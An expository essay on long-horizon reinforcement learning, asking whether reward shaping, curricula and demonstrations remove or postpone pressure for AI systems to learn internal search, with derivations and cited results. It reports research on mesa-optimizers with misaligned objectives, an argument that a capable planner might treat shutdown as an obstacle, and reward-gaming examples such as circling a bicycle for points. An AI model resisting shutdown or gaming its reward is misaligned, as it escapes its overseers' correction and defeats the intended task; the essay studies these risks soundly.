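# Reward shaping, curricula and demonstrations, and the pressure on AI systems to learn search

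## Long-horizon training and why it might produce learned search

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Much of the early work was on games and robots. Developers now also use the method to turn language models into agents that browse the web, write software and do other tasks that take many steps.

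If a system is rewarded only for finishing a long task, learned habits may not be enough to complete it, and training may come to favour systems that plan ahead. But developers often help the system by adding rewards along the way, starting with easier tasks, supplying examples to imitate or splitting the task into pieces. These aids might remove the pressure to learn planning, merely delay it, or make it possible to learn planning at all.

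### States, actions and rewards

*From Outcomes to Actions* (2026), a paper on training language agents, uses the standard formal description of a task, the Markov decision process. It has five parts: a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a reward function, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The agent's rule for acting is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Training aims at the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all rewards, each weighted by how late it arrives:

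$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is discounted to about 37 per cent of its value. Language agents typically train with $\gamma = 1$, so a reward for success at the end counts in full, however many steps came before it.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, ending in success, failure or a time-out. It defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions it takes to complete. People often confuse the horizon, which is a property of the task, with the amount of text a model can take in at once.

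*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-style overview, defines a reward as sparse when it is zero for almost all states and actions. The agent then gets feedback only when it reaches the goal, which happens rarely. A dense reward gives feedback at many steps. For example, a chess program rewarded only for winning has a sparse reward, which becomes denser if the program is also rewarded for each piece it captures. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,547 papers and found that a single score at the end becomes less informative as horizons grow, and that researchers respond by creating signals for individual steps.

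### Habits and search

Consider two people driving home from work. The first turns left at the bakery and right at the bridge, each landmark setting off the next turn. The second finds the bridge closed, thinks of the ring road and the ferry, estimates how long each would take, and picks the quicker. The first driver has a reactive policy: a mapping from situation to action that rests on learned associations and compares no future courses of action. The second driver is searching, which here means choosing an action by considering possible courses of action and predicting and evaluating their consequences. (Planning and look-ahead are other names for the same thing.)

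A driver who follows habit and one who plans the route make the same turns on an ordinary evening. Even a detour around a closed bridge may be habit if the driver has met the closure fifty times. So we often can't tell from behaviour alone which kind of driver we are watching, and the same is true of AI systems.

The second driver could compare the routes in her head or on paper. A language model can likewise do a written search, in the text it produces before it answers or acts, or an internal search, in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes between input and output. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found internal search in a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The network forms plans in its activations, and the paper showed that these plans influence its moves. The two kinds of search may also substitute for each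 other, since a model that writes out its options has less need to compare them in its activations.

### The argument that training can produce a searcher

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known case for expecting learned search. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it runs no search; the person who designed it was the optimizer. A training algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through settings of a network's parameters. If the network it produces is also an optimizer, the training algorithm is called the base optimizer and the network a mesa-optimizer (from the Greek for "below").

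Hubinger and colleagues give two reasons why training might go this way. One is that search generalises well across varied situations. They measure optimization in bits, one bit being enough to halve the set of policies still in the running, and suppose that a given level of performance takes some minimum number of bits. Training can provide those bits beforehand by tuning habits, or the trained system can provide them on the spot by searching. Let the environment contain $N$ kinds of situation, each of which calls for a completely different policy, and let training have $P$ bits to spend. Building a system able to contribute $x$ bits of search whenever it runs costs $f(x)$ of them. The remainder goes into habits, spread over all $N$ situations, so each situation receives

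$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

bits, and the model assumes that training settles on the $x$ that makes this sum largest.

As an invented example, let $P = 1000$ and suppose each bit of search takes 20 bits of training. With 10 situations, a system that relies only on habits gets 100 bits in each, while one that puts everything into search gets 50, so habits do better. With 100 situations, habits provide only 10 bits each, but search still provides 50 because the same routine, trained once, works in every situation. The crossover is at $N = 20$.

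The other reason is compression. Training tends to favour simpler solutions, and a search procedure can be a very short description of a very complicated policy. Hubinger and colleagues imagine training on a single long, intricate maze. A general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every correct turn, so training that favours short solutions might produce a general maze solver from that one maze. Go and chess are similar in that they have an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, tree search guided by rules of thumb, does well in nearly all of them.

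The paper also lists reasons why training might not produce search. A handful of rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so search would add nothing. Penalising computation time favours habits worked out in advance. Many systems in 2019 used vastly more computation in training than in running, and the paper says this would probably produce a network of finely tuned habits. It describes the formula as a toy model with questionable assumptions and the work as a whole as "still only speculative".

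### The added step: long horizons and sparse rewards

The paper's conditions for mesa-optimization concern variety and complexity, not long horizons or sparse rewards. Its maze example comes closest to addressing horizon length, since a longer route takes longer to write down. The idea that long tasks with one reward at the end strengthen the pressure to learn search is a later inference, which takes several steps to reach.

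A longer horizon can raise $N$ in the formula above. Two options at each of 30 steps make about a billion possible courses of action, and early differences can lead to situations for which training never tuned a habit. If reward is also sparse, the system gets none along the way to show which next step is good. It needs some way to connect its present action with the distant result, and one way is to predict consequences. Long-horizon training might therefore produce learned search, but each step in this argument is plausible but unproven, and some researchers doubt that training favours search at all.

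Published versions of the step vary in how well they support it. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, simply lists tasks that require planning or strategic reasoning as a third pressure, alongside compression and variety. This is close to circular, because a task that requires planning rewards planning. The open question is which long tasks require it.

The November 2023 blog post *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that to reach a distant target in a large and surprising world, a system has to keep turning back towards the target whenever something knocks it off course, and that this looks like wanting from the outside. The post presents this as nearly a tautology and doesn't claim that anything inside the system resembles human desire, though it describes a skilled long-term planner without fairly strong internal optimization as hard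 to imagine. The argument doesn't show that such a system must use search, because a system can keep returning to a target without comparing possible futures, as a thermostat does when it keeps a room at 20 degrees.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers training with episodes as long as a month. Systems trained that way would plausibly be more used to reasoning about the long-term consequences of their actions and model those consequences better. But Carlsmith assumes the systems already pursue goals, so the passage is more relevant to how far ahead they look than to whether they learned to search.

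The nearest thing to a proof concerns an ingredient of search. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that receive a goal made up of subgoals, to be achieved in order. The number of subgoals is the goal's depth, $n$. Suppose that for every goal up to depth $n$ the agent's chance of success is at least $(1 - \delta)$ times the best achievable chance. Then its policy alone contains enough information to reconstruct a world model, that is, an estimate $\hat{P}$ of the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

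$$\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The reconstruction gives the agent goals that offer a choice between two options. Its choice shows which option is more likely to succeed, and enough of these choices make it possible to estimate the transition probabilities. For a fifty-fifty transition, the error in the estimate is at most 0.1 for a perfect agent at depth 51, and also for an agent at depth 101 that manages only half the achievable success rate. Even a fairly unreliable agent therefore needs a better world model to handle goals of greater depth. But an agent can provably be optimal for immediate goals while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and to less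 general agents.

This supports the link between long horizons and prediction, within limits. Richens and colleagues note that they prove the policy contains a world model but leave open whether the agent uses it to plan. The agent must also be competent at a range of goals, so variety matters here as it did in 2019, and repeating one long task would not meet the condition. The theorem applies however the agent became competent, whether it learned from dense rewards, demonstrations or bare success.

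### What a searching system might pursue

A search process ranks options by some standard, but ordinary training rewards actions without checking the standard behind them. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. Throughout training, reaching doors and reaching red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may still navigate expertly, but to a red object instead of a door. They call the task of matching a mesa-optimizer's objective to the training objective the inner alignment problem.

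In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern describes a comparable arrangement in nature and in markets, where a slow but accurate outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, shapes a faster inner process that may be misguided. A single reward at the end of a long task resembles such a test because it comes rarely, and much can happen inside the system between rewards. The 2023 blog post adds that a system skilled at getting around obstacles might treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

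When Hubinger and colleagues wrote about mesa-optimizers, no trained system was an accepted example of one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) presents a Sokoban-playing network as an example. If the usual training aids do remove the pressure towards search, developers can use them to reduce this kind of risk. But if search can only be learned with the aids, developers who use them are already increasing that risk.

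### Four aids to training

Reward shaping adds rewards to the original objective to guide learning. *FALCA* (2026) is a method for training agents that research difficult questions over many rounds of retrieval. It rewards individual turns and longer segments of an attempt as well as the final result.

A curriculum is an ordering or mixture of training tasks that lets the learner start from easy ones. *h1* (2025) chained primary-school arithmetic problems into longer and longer sequences and rewarded only the final answer. This raised accuracy on competition-level problems by a factor of up to 2.06.

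A demonstration is a recorded sequence of actions that the learner trains to imitate. According to *Environments as Scaffold* (2026), developers typically train language agents on demonstrations as a warm-up before any reinforcement learning.

Task decomposition splits a long task into short parts to train on or execute separately. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that training on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation was steadier when goals were broken into subgoals and the agent could combine several steps into one action.

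### Three things an aid can change

To ask whether an aid "removes the pressure to plan" is to run together three separate matters.

A training aid can change which policies are optimal. For example, if an agent gets extra reward for collecting coins on the way to the exit, the best policy may be to keep collecting coins and never leave. Other aids don't change the optimal policies. One example is a shaping reward computed in a particular way from a potential, which is a number assigned to each state. Even then, the optimal policy doesn't determine how a system chooses its moves, because a large table of memorised moves and a search procedure can implement the same policy.

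An aid can also change which computation training reaches first. Training improves a network through many small adjustments, each of which has to help, more or less, by itself. Hubinger and colleagues call the difficulty of finding a given algorithm this way its reachability. They note that search may be hard to reach, because much of a search procedure might have to be in place before it improves performance at all. Intermediate rewards could reinforce the parts of that procedure one by one, but they could equally reinforce a set of habits that does well enough to leave little reward for search to add.

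Finally, an aid can determine whether training gets any signal. An agent that must get 24 either-or choices right by picking at random succeeds about once in 17 million attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a simulated task of about this difficulty, in which a single success took more than 12 million samples. It also proves that the signal in the training updates shrinks exponentially relative to the noise as the horizon lengthens. Until the agent first succeeds, an outcome-only reward does not favour planning over any other behaviour.

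The problem persists after the first successes. Many current methods sample a group of attempts at the same task and reinforce those that beat the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. About 66 per cent of groups were like this in the training runs behind *FALCA*. Adding rewards for turns and segments restored differences between attempts, and the average score rose from 61.2 to 64.7. The agents also took more turns and sent more queries, which shows that they were more persistent but not whether they had begun to look ahead.

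Some researchers think dense guidance makes look-ahead unnecessary, because an agent can simply take whichever next step the reward marks as best. Others expect shaping only to delay the pressure to learn search, which would return when tasks go beyond what the guidance covers. A third view is that sparse rewards can teach planning, but only after a curriculum has made success achievable. Advocates of task decomposition would leave long-range planning to people and train AI systems on short pieces of work.

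## The view that dense guidance makes look-ahead unnecessary

Some people expect dense guidance to remove the pressure to learn search because they think a good enough intermediate reward can show whether each step is right. A learner driver whose instructor knows every road and closure, and immediately marks each turn right or wrong, can learn to drive perfect journeys one junction at a time without ever comparing two routes. They think a good enough reward can provide the same kind of feedback. The idea has an exact mathematical version, which is correct. The disagreement is mostly about how close real training comes to it.

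### How an immediate reward can contain the future

Let $\Phi(s)$ be the potential of state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, potential-based shaping pays it, on top of the ordinary reward $r$,

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that potential-based shaping rewards leave the optimal policies unchanged whatever the potential, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

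The potential that matters most here is the optimal value $V^*(s)$, the total future reward obtainable from $s$ by acting as well as possible. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the total when the agent first takes action $a$ and acts as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s')\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that might follow. The best action achieves the optimal value, so $\max_a Q^*(s,a) = V^*(s)$. The difference $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$ is the action's optimal advantage. It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is what the agent gives up by choosing $a$.

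Now use $V^*$ as the potential. The expected shaped reward of an action is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^*(s')\right] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a).$$

The first step works because $V^*(s)$ doesn't depend on what happens next, and the other two steps only apply the definitions. So the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest advantage, which makes it optimal. The immediate reward already accounts for all the action's consequences, however distant.

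### A goal behind a wall

Suppose an agent on a grid moves one square up, down, left or right at a time, and stays where it is if it walks into a wall. It starts at (0,0), and the goal is two squares to the right, at (2,0). Walls occupy (1,0), (0,1), (1,1), (0,-1) and (1,-1), so the agent starts in a dead end that opens only to the left. The shortest path to the goal takes 8 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1 and the discount factor is 1, so the optimal value of a square is minus the number of steps in the shortest path from it to the goal.

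A designer who hasn't worked out the route might use minus the straight-line distance to the goal as the potential, while one who has can use minus the length of the shortest route. The table gives the shaping rewards along one of the two shortest routes, which are mirror images of each other.

| Step | Square reached | Straight-line potential: reward | Running total | Route-length potential: reward |
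|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (-1,0) | -1.00 | -1.00 | +1 |
| 2 | (-1,1) | -0.16 | -1.16 | +1 |
| 3 | (-1,2) | -0.44 | -1.61 | +1 |
| 4 | (0,2) | +0.78 | -0.83 | +1 |
| 5 | (1,2) | +0.59 | -0.24 | +1 |
| 6 | (2,2) | +0.24 | 0.00 | +1 |
| 7 | (2,1) | +1.00 | +1.00 | +1 |
| 8 | (2,0) | +1.00 | +2.00 | +1 |

With the straight-line potential, the first correct step scores -1, while bumping into a wall scores 0, so an agent that takes the best immediate reward will bump into the wall forever. Even if it is moved to (-1,0), it will walk straight back, because returning scores +1. Adding up the rewards along possible routes helps only if the agent looks at least 7 steps ahead, since no shorter route has a net gain. From (-1,2) onwards, taking the best immediate reward leads all the way to the goal. The straight-line potential therefore fails near the obstacle, where the agent needs guidance, but works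 reasonably well elsewhere.

With the route-length potential, every correct step scores +1, every bump 0 and every step backwards -1. Subtracting the step penalty of 1 gives 0, -1 and -2, which are the optimal advantages, so one step of look-ahead is enough everywhere. Both potentials leave the same routes optimal.

This example depends partly on the penalty for each step. Suppose instead that the only reward were 1 for reaching the goal, still without discounting or a time limit. Every square would have an optimal value of 1, because the goal is reachable from all of them and delay carries no penalty. The perfect potential would be flat, so the shaping reward would be zero everywhere. Language agents often train on almost this kind of reward. For them, the optimal value drops only when a step lowers the chance of eventual success, for instance by deleting a file that the agent will need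 or by using up a limited number of turns. Shaping with the optimal value would penalise serious mistakes but not harmless detours.

### "Dense rewards need no lookahead"

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) prove a theorem titled "Dense rewards need no lookahead" in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. The theorem applies, under two conditions, to agents that see only part of their surroundings and have to remember the rest.

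One condition, structural density, concerns memory. A finite-state machine represents the task's reward if it reads the agent's observations and actions and outputs rewards that match the task's expected return for every policy. The reward is structurally dense if at least one such machine exists and every such machine must track all the history needed to predict the next observation and reward. The other condition, potential density, concerns timing. It holds if no potential could improve on the policy of taking the highest immediate reward. When both hold, that greedy policy is optimal.

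The proof uses the derivation above. Shaping with the optimal value makes the greedy policy optimal, so if no potential improves the greedy policy, it must have been optimal already. The second condition is therefore almost the same as the conclusion. The theorem is true, but a developer can't apply it just because a reward arrives often, since "dense" here doesn't mean frequent.

In one of the paper's tasks, the agent watches a sequence of ten symbols and must then reproduce it in reverse, and the first error ends the attempt. One version gives a tenth of a point immediately for each correct symbol, and the greedy policy is optimal. The other version withholds these rewards until the attempt ends, then gives them all together. A greedy agent that has got a few symbols right will then make a mistake on purpose, because ending the attempt brings the reward forward. Despite this difference,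 a standard recurrent network, the GRU, learned to reproduce the whole sequence 91 per cent of the time with immediate rewards and 90 per cent with delayed ones. Malegaonkar and colleagues caution that the theorem describes the planning problem a reward sets up, not how a learning algorithm converges on a solution.

Their main experiments test which behavior a frequent reward has to encourage. In one task, the agent crosses a grid along an invisible path that changes with each attempt. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start of the same path, so it has to remember which squares were safe. With a reward only at the goal, RetNet, a network with a recurrent memory, had a success rate of 0.16. When the agent also earned 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, the rate rose to 0.75. With an equally dense reward for re-entering squares the agent already knew, the rate was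 0.07, although the best policy was still to head for the goal.

This is good evidence that a dense reward helps only if it tracks something the task requires. The task tested memory (and the exploration needed to fill it), so the result is not evidence about planning. If anything, it suggests some caution about calling look-ahead "unnecessary". A network with no memory scored 0.06 with the sparse reward and 0.05 with the helpful dense one, so the guidance trained the ability the task required but did not replace it.

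### The learner has to be short-sighted too

A perfect potential makes it safe for a learner to consider only immediate rewards, but doesn't cause it to do so. *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan, 2021) points out that an ordinary training algorithm gets no shortcut from a potential equal to the optimal value, because it still uses the original discount factor and so keeps exploring to learn the long-term consequences of each action. The reward contains no signal that this exploration is unnecessary.

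Their remedy changes the discount as well as the reward. They start with a heuristic $h(s)$, a guess at the optimal value, and choose a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The agent then trains on

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) + (1-\lambda)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[h(s')\right], \qquad \tilde{\gamma} = \lambda\gamma.$$

At $\lambda = 1$ this is the original task. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent counts only the next reward, and the heuristic's estimate replaces all later ones. By the usual rule of thumb, the horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, so a discount factor of 0.99 means looking about 100 steps ahead. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ cuts that to about 2. The shorter horizon introduces bias, because the agent now partly pursues whatever the heuristic favours. Cheng and colleagues therefore raise $\lambda$ during training, which lengthens the horizon again and weakens the heuristic's influence. They report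 faster learning in simulated robot control and in procedurally generated games.

The heuristic used as the potential can be badly wrong about how much a state is worth, provided that it puts the states in the right order. The paper illustrates this with a row of ten squares on which the agent starts near the left end. A small reward lies close by on the left. Going right is better but begins with a loss. An agent with a halved discount factor and no heuristic goes left. If the heuristic is the value of that short-sighted policy, the agent still doesn't find the best policy at $\lambda = 0.5$ and needs a $\lambda$ closer to 1. If the heuristic is instead the value of moving at random, the agent finds the best policy with $\lambda$ at 0.5 or below. Random movement earns even less from the starting square than the short-sighted policy does, but it is a better guide because its values rise and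 fall along the row in the same way as the optimal ones.

### How much look-ahead ordinary tasks require

Random play is a good guide surprisingly often. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) bases a measure of difficulty on a very simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy. To choose its first move, the algorithm tries every sequence of $k$ actions $m$ times, finishing each attempt with random play, and averages the total rewards for each sequence. It takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average, then chooses each later move the same way.

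With $A$ actions available at each of $T$ steps, the algorithm uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps of experience, which is the same as $T^2 A^{k + \log_A m}$. The effective horizon is the exponent,

$$H = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right),$$

where $m_k$ is the smallest number of repetitions that gives at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It is roughly the depth of look-ahead needed to find the next best action when random play judges what follows. A task can have a long effective horizon because it takes deep trial and error, or because random play says so little that the algorithm has to repeat it many times. With two actions, $k = 1$ and $m = 1024$, for example, $H$ is 11.

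Three simple cases show how reward density affects $H$. If only one sequence of $T$ actions earns any reward, $H$ is about $T$, and no method can do much better than trying every sequence. If every correct action earns a reward of 1, $H$ barely grows with $T$. If those rewards are instead added up and given at the end, $H$ stays just as low, because random play after a good first move still has a higher average score than random play after a bad one. The reward in this third case comes only once per attempt, but it is finely graded. By this measure, the difficulty comes from all-or-nothing scoring rather than from delay itself.

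Laidlaw and colleagues then calculated bounds on the effective horizon for 155 deterministic environments: 67 Atari games, 55 Procgen levels and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid, some of them shortened. In 104 of the 155, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action that would earn the most on average if every later action were random. PPO, a widely used training algorithm, found an optimal policy in 80 of those 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) added a 25 per cent chance at each step that the game would repeat the agent's previous action instead of the one it chose. In more than half of these noisier versions, the same rule still came within 5 per cent of the best achievable score.

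So many standard benchmarks reward hardly any look-ahead even without shaping, which leaves shaping little pressure to remove. Success on them is therefore weak evidence about tasks that do need look-ahead. The measure also describes the look-ahead that training needs to find good actions, which is different from search inside the trained system. For a deterministic game, the simple algorithm produces a fixed list of moves. The game has the same start and the same responses every time, so a memorised list always works, and the variety that Hubinger and colleagues thought would favour search is missing.

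The same study directly examined two training aids. For shaping, it compared predicted and actual changes in the amount of experience needed across 77 shaped versions of the 33 grid worlds. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another standard algorithm, and the typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. The paper calls this accurate, which seems too strong. A simpler measure, which counts only how many steps of reward the agent must consider, had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70).

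The same results include some older measures that ignore the reward and therefore predict that shaping changes nothing. Their predictions were typically off by a factor of only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, so in at least half of the comparisons, shaping raised or lowered the experience needed by no more than those factors. In theory, a potential can turn the hardest kind of task into the easiest, but most of the potentials people wrote for these small grids had much smaller effects.

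To test the other aid, the researchers started PPO in 82 of the 155 cases from policies that had already learned from human play or from similar environments. The algorithm then judged each move by how well a half-competent player, rather than a random one, would do after it. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the effective horizon predicted the resulting change well, while rival measures either ignored the starting policy or were very inaccurate. Imitation can therefore shorten the look-ahead that training needs, much as a better potential does.

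### Rewards designed for shallow planners

If guidance and look-ahead can replace each other, we should be able to trade one for the other in a single agent. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, did this with a simulated bird that hunts worms at the ends of three short corridors. The bird learns a model of its surroundings and plans exactly $d$ steps ahead. From the worst position it needs 8 steps to reach a worm, so a bird with a smaller $d$ sometimes finds no reward within $d$ steps and moves at random.

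The researchers gave the bird a different reward from the one they cared about. It combined a reward for eating with a bonus of $1 - 1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The bonus favors actions the bird hasn't taken lately, which turns aimless wandering into a systematic sweep of the corridors. For each depth from 0 to 9, the researchers looked for the weighting of the two parts that led the bird to eat the most worms.

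The designed reward made no difference at depth 0, where the agent doesn't plan and so ignores every reward, or at depth 8 and above, where planning with the ordinary reward was already optimal. At depths in between it helped a great deal, and at some of them the bird did at least as well as one that planned two steps further with the ordinary reward. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from a reward that differs from its designer's goal.

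In a companion experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit but could see a worm only when standing on it. With the ordinary reward, it ate almost nothing, far less than a bird moving at random. With the designed reward, it ate 0.075 worms per step, compared with 0.115 for an agent that also kept track of where it had already looked. So designed rewards can make up for a poor picture of the world as well as for shallow planning.

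This is a very direct demonstration of the trade, but it concerns planners that people built. It doesn't show whether a network in training would skip learning to plan because its reward made planning less useful. The bonus contains no information about where the worms are, so the useful reward was not a disguised solution. But the researchers had to search for the right weights by simulating the bird again and again under different weightings.

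### Someone has to solve the problem first

The main objection to this view is that designing a perfect potential requires having already solved the problem. To get the route lengths for the grid, the designer has to start from the goal and number the squares outwards, giving 1 to those next to it, 2 to their neighbours, and so on round the walls. By the time the numbering reaches the agent, the designer knows the shortest route from every numbered square and could give the agent its route directly. This is easy on a small grid. Nobody can do it for a month of software development, and a designer who could would have little need to train an agent for the job.

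Defenders of the view can reply that a rough potential will do, and the row of ten squares supports them. There is a limit to this, though. Suppose that the potential is never off by more than $\varepsilon$. An agent that picks the best immediate reward may then overrate the action it takes by $\gamma\varepsilon$ and underrate the best one by as much, so it can lose up to $2\gamma\varepsilon$ on each step. Over a whole attempt the discounted losses add up to at most

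$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

If success is worth 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the potential allows a total loss of 1.98, so the guarantee is worthless. To guarantee a loss of no more than 0.1, the potential has to be accurate to about 0.0005. Planning $n$ steps ahead before consulting the potential replaces the $\gamma$ in the numerator with $\gamma^n$. At a discount factor of 0.99, halving the bound requires either planning 70 steps ahead or halving the error in the potential. These are worst cases, and a potential whose values are inaccurate but correctly ordered can do far better. Still, the accuracy requirement tightens as the horizon grows, so it is strictest on the long tasks that raised the question of learned search.

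Sometimes a program can do the work of producing dense guidance. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026, *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*) train language models on optimisation puzzles in a framework called OPT*. In the knapsack puzzle, for instance, the model picks items one at a time to get the highest total value within a weight limit. After each pick, an exact solver works out the best score still attainable from the partial solution. The model's reward for the step is the change in that score, $V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, which is potential-based shaping with the optimal value as the potential and a discount factor of 1. A pick that leaves the best attainable score unchanged earns 0, and one that lowers it earns a negative reward equal to the drop.

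The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters to make four decisions per puzzle, then tested it without the solver on 256 new puzzles per type, eight times each. When trained with a reward only at the end, it found the exact optimum of a knapsack puzzle in 1.95 per cent of attempts. Step-by-step rewards from the solver raised this to 5.62 per cent. A variant that used the solver's scores only to rank the model's attempts against each other at each turn reached 10.45 per cent. This further supports the idea that the order of the scores matters more than their size.

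The results were mixed on another puzzle, in which the model assigns workers to roles. The final reward alone gave 9.03 per cent, the solver's rewards 7.62 and the ranking 9.33, and the model trained on the final reward was the most likely to find a near-optimal solution at least once in eight attempts. Even a perfect potential, then, doesn't reliably beat a plain final reward when the task is only four steps long. Each set-up was also trained only once, and the reported margins of error cover the choice of test puzzles but not random variation between training runs.

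This arrangement moves the search from the learner to the solver. It works only where a solver exists and is fast enough to run on every partial solution, and Astorga and colleagues name both as limits of the method. For puzzles too large for the solver, they have the language model explore many possible solutions and then train it on the best ones it finds, so the learner does the search again.

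The derivation leaves open how a trained model recognises the best step by itself, which it has to do in the test without the solver. A shaping reward arrives only after the agent has acted, and in use it doesn't arrive at all. Where the same few situations keep coming back, as on the grid, the agent can remember which step was rewarded. In a knapsack puzzle it has never seen, the model needs either a good rule of thumb or some search of its own to match the answer the solver would have found by searching. The models in this experiment write out their reasoning before each pick, which gives them room to search in writing. We can't tell from the scores alone whether better training made them do this or just gave them better rules of thumb.

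## The view that shaping only postpones the pressure

Where no exact solver exists, guidance is an estimate, and an agent that always follows it will sometimes go wrong. Some people therefore expect shaping to delay the pressure to plan without removing it. They think a shaped reward helps the system learn useful habits early but leaves the original goal in place, so once better habits can't increase the reward further, the remaining reward goes to systems that look ahead. Shaping provably preserves the goal under the right conditions, but the prediction that training will then produce look-ahead is much less certain.

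### Why the shaping terms cancel

To see why potential-based shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged, as Ng and colleagues proved, follow an agent through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$ and add up its shaping rewards, each with its discount:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Shaping adds the potential of each intermediate state when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves, with the same discount both times, so those terms cancel and only the terms for the first and last states remain. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt ends, the shaping rewards add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which the agent can't influence. In the grid example, the starting square had a straight-line potential of -2, so the shaping rewards added up to 2 at the goal on any route.

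Shaping therefore shifts the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which preserves the full ranking of policies. This is the strongest support for the postponement view, because if looking ahead would have earned an agent an extra 0.3 under the original reward, it earns the same extra 0.3 under the shaped one.

The condition on endings is easy to break. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 for a program that passes all ten tests, and its potential is 0.1 for each test passed so far. If the agent keeps its potential when the attempt ends, a policy that always passes exactly seven tests earns 0.7. A policy that passes all ten in 30 per cent of attempts, and none in the rest, averages 0.6. The first policy ranks higher, although it never passes all ten tests. To preserve the original goal, the designer has to subtract the potential at the end of the attempt.

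The course notes *Reward Shaping* trace the result to Porteus in 1975 and credit Devlin and Kudenko (2012) with extending it to potentials that change over time. The shaping rewards still cancel in that case, provided the potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state equals the potential added when it arrived.

Other kinds of shaping have no such guarantee. Ng and colleagues proved that, unless we assume more about the task, any other change to the reward except rescaling it may make a worse policy optimal. In the best-known example, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles near the start.

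Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away and the agent earns a point for each metre of progress but loses none for moving away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points. Riding in a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer on one half of the lap and takes it 60 metres back on the other, so each lap earns about 60 points and 17 laps earn more than reaching the goal. With a potential, the agent would lose as many points moving away as it gained moving closer. Without one, the shaping removes the pressure to plan a route to the goal rather than postponing it, because the best policy no longer goes there and look-ahead would only make the agent better at circling.

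### A head start for the learner

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved something more specific about what shaping does during learning. Many algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the optimal total $Q^*(s,a)$. After each step they compare the estimate with what happened,

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

and move it part of the way towards closing the gap $\delta$.

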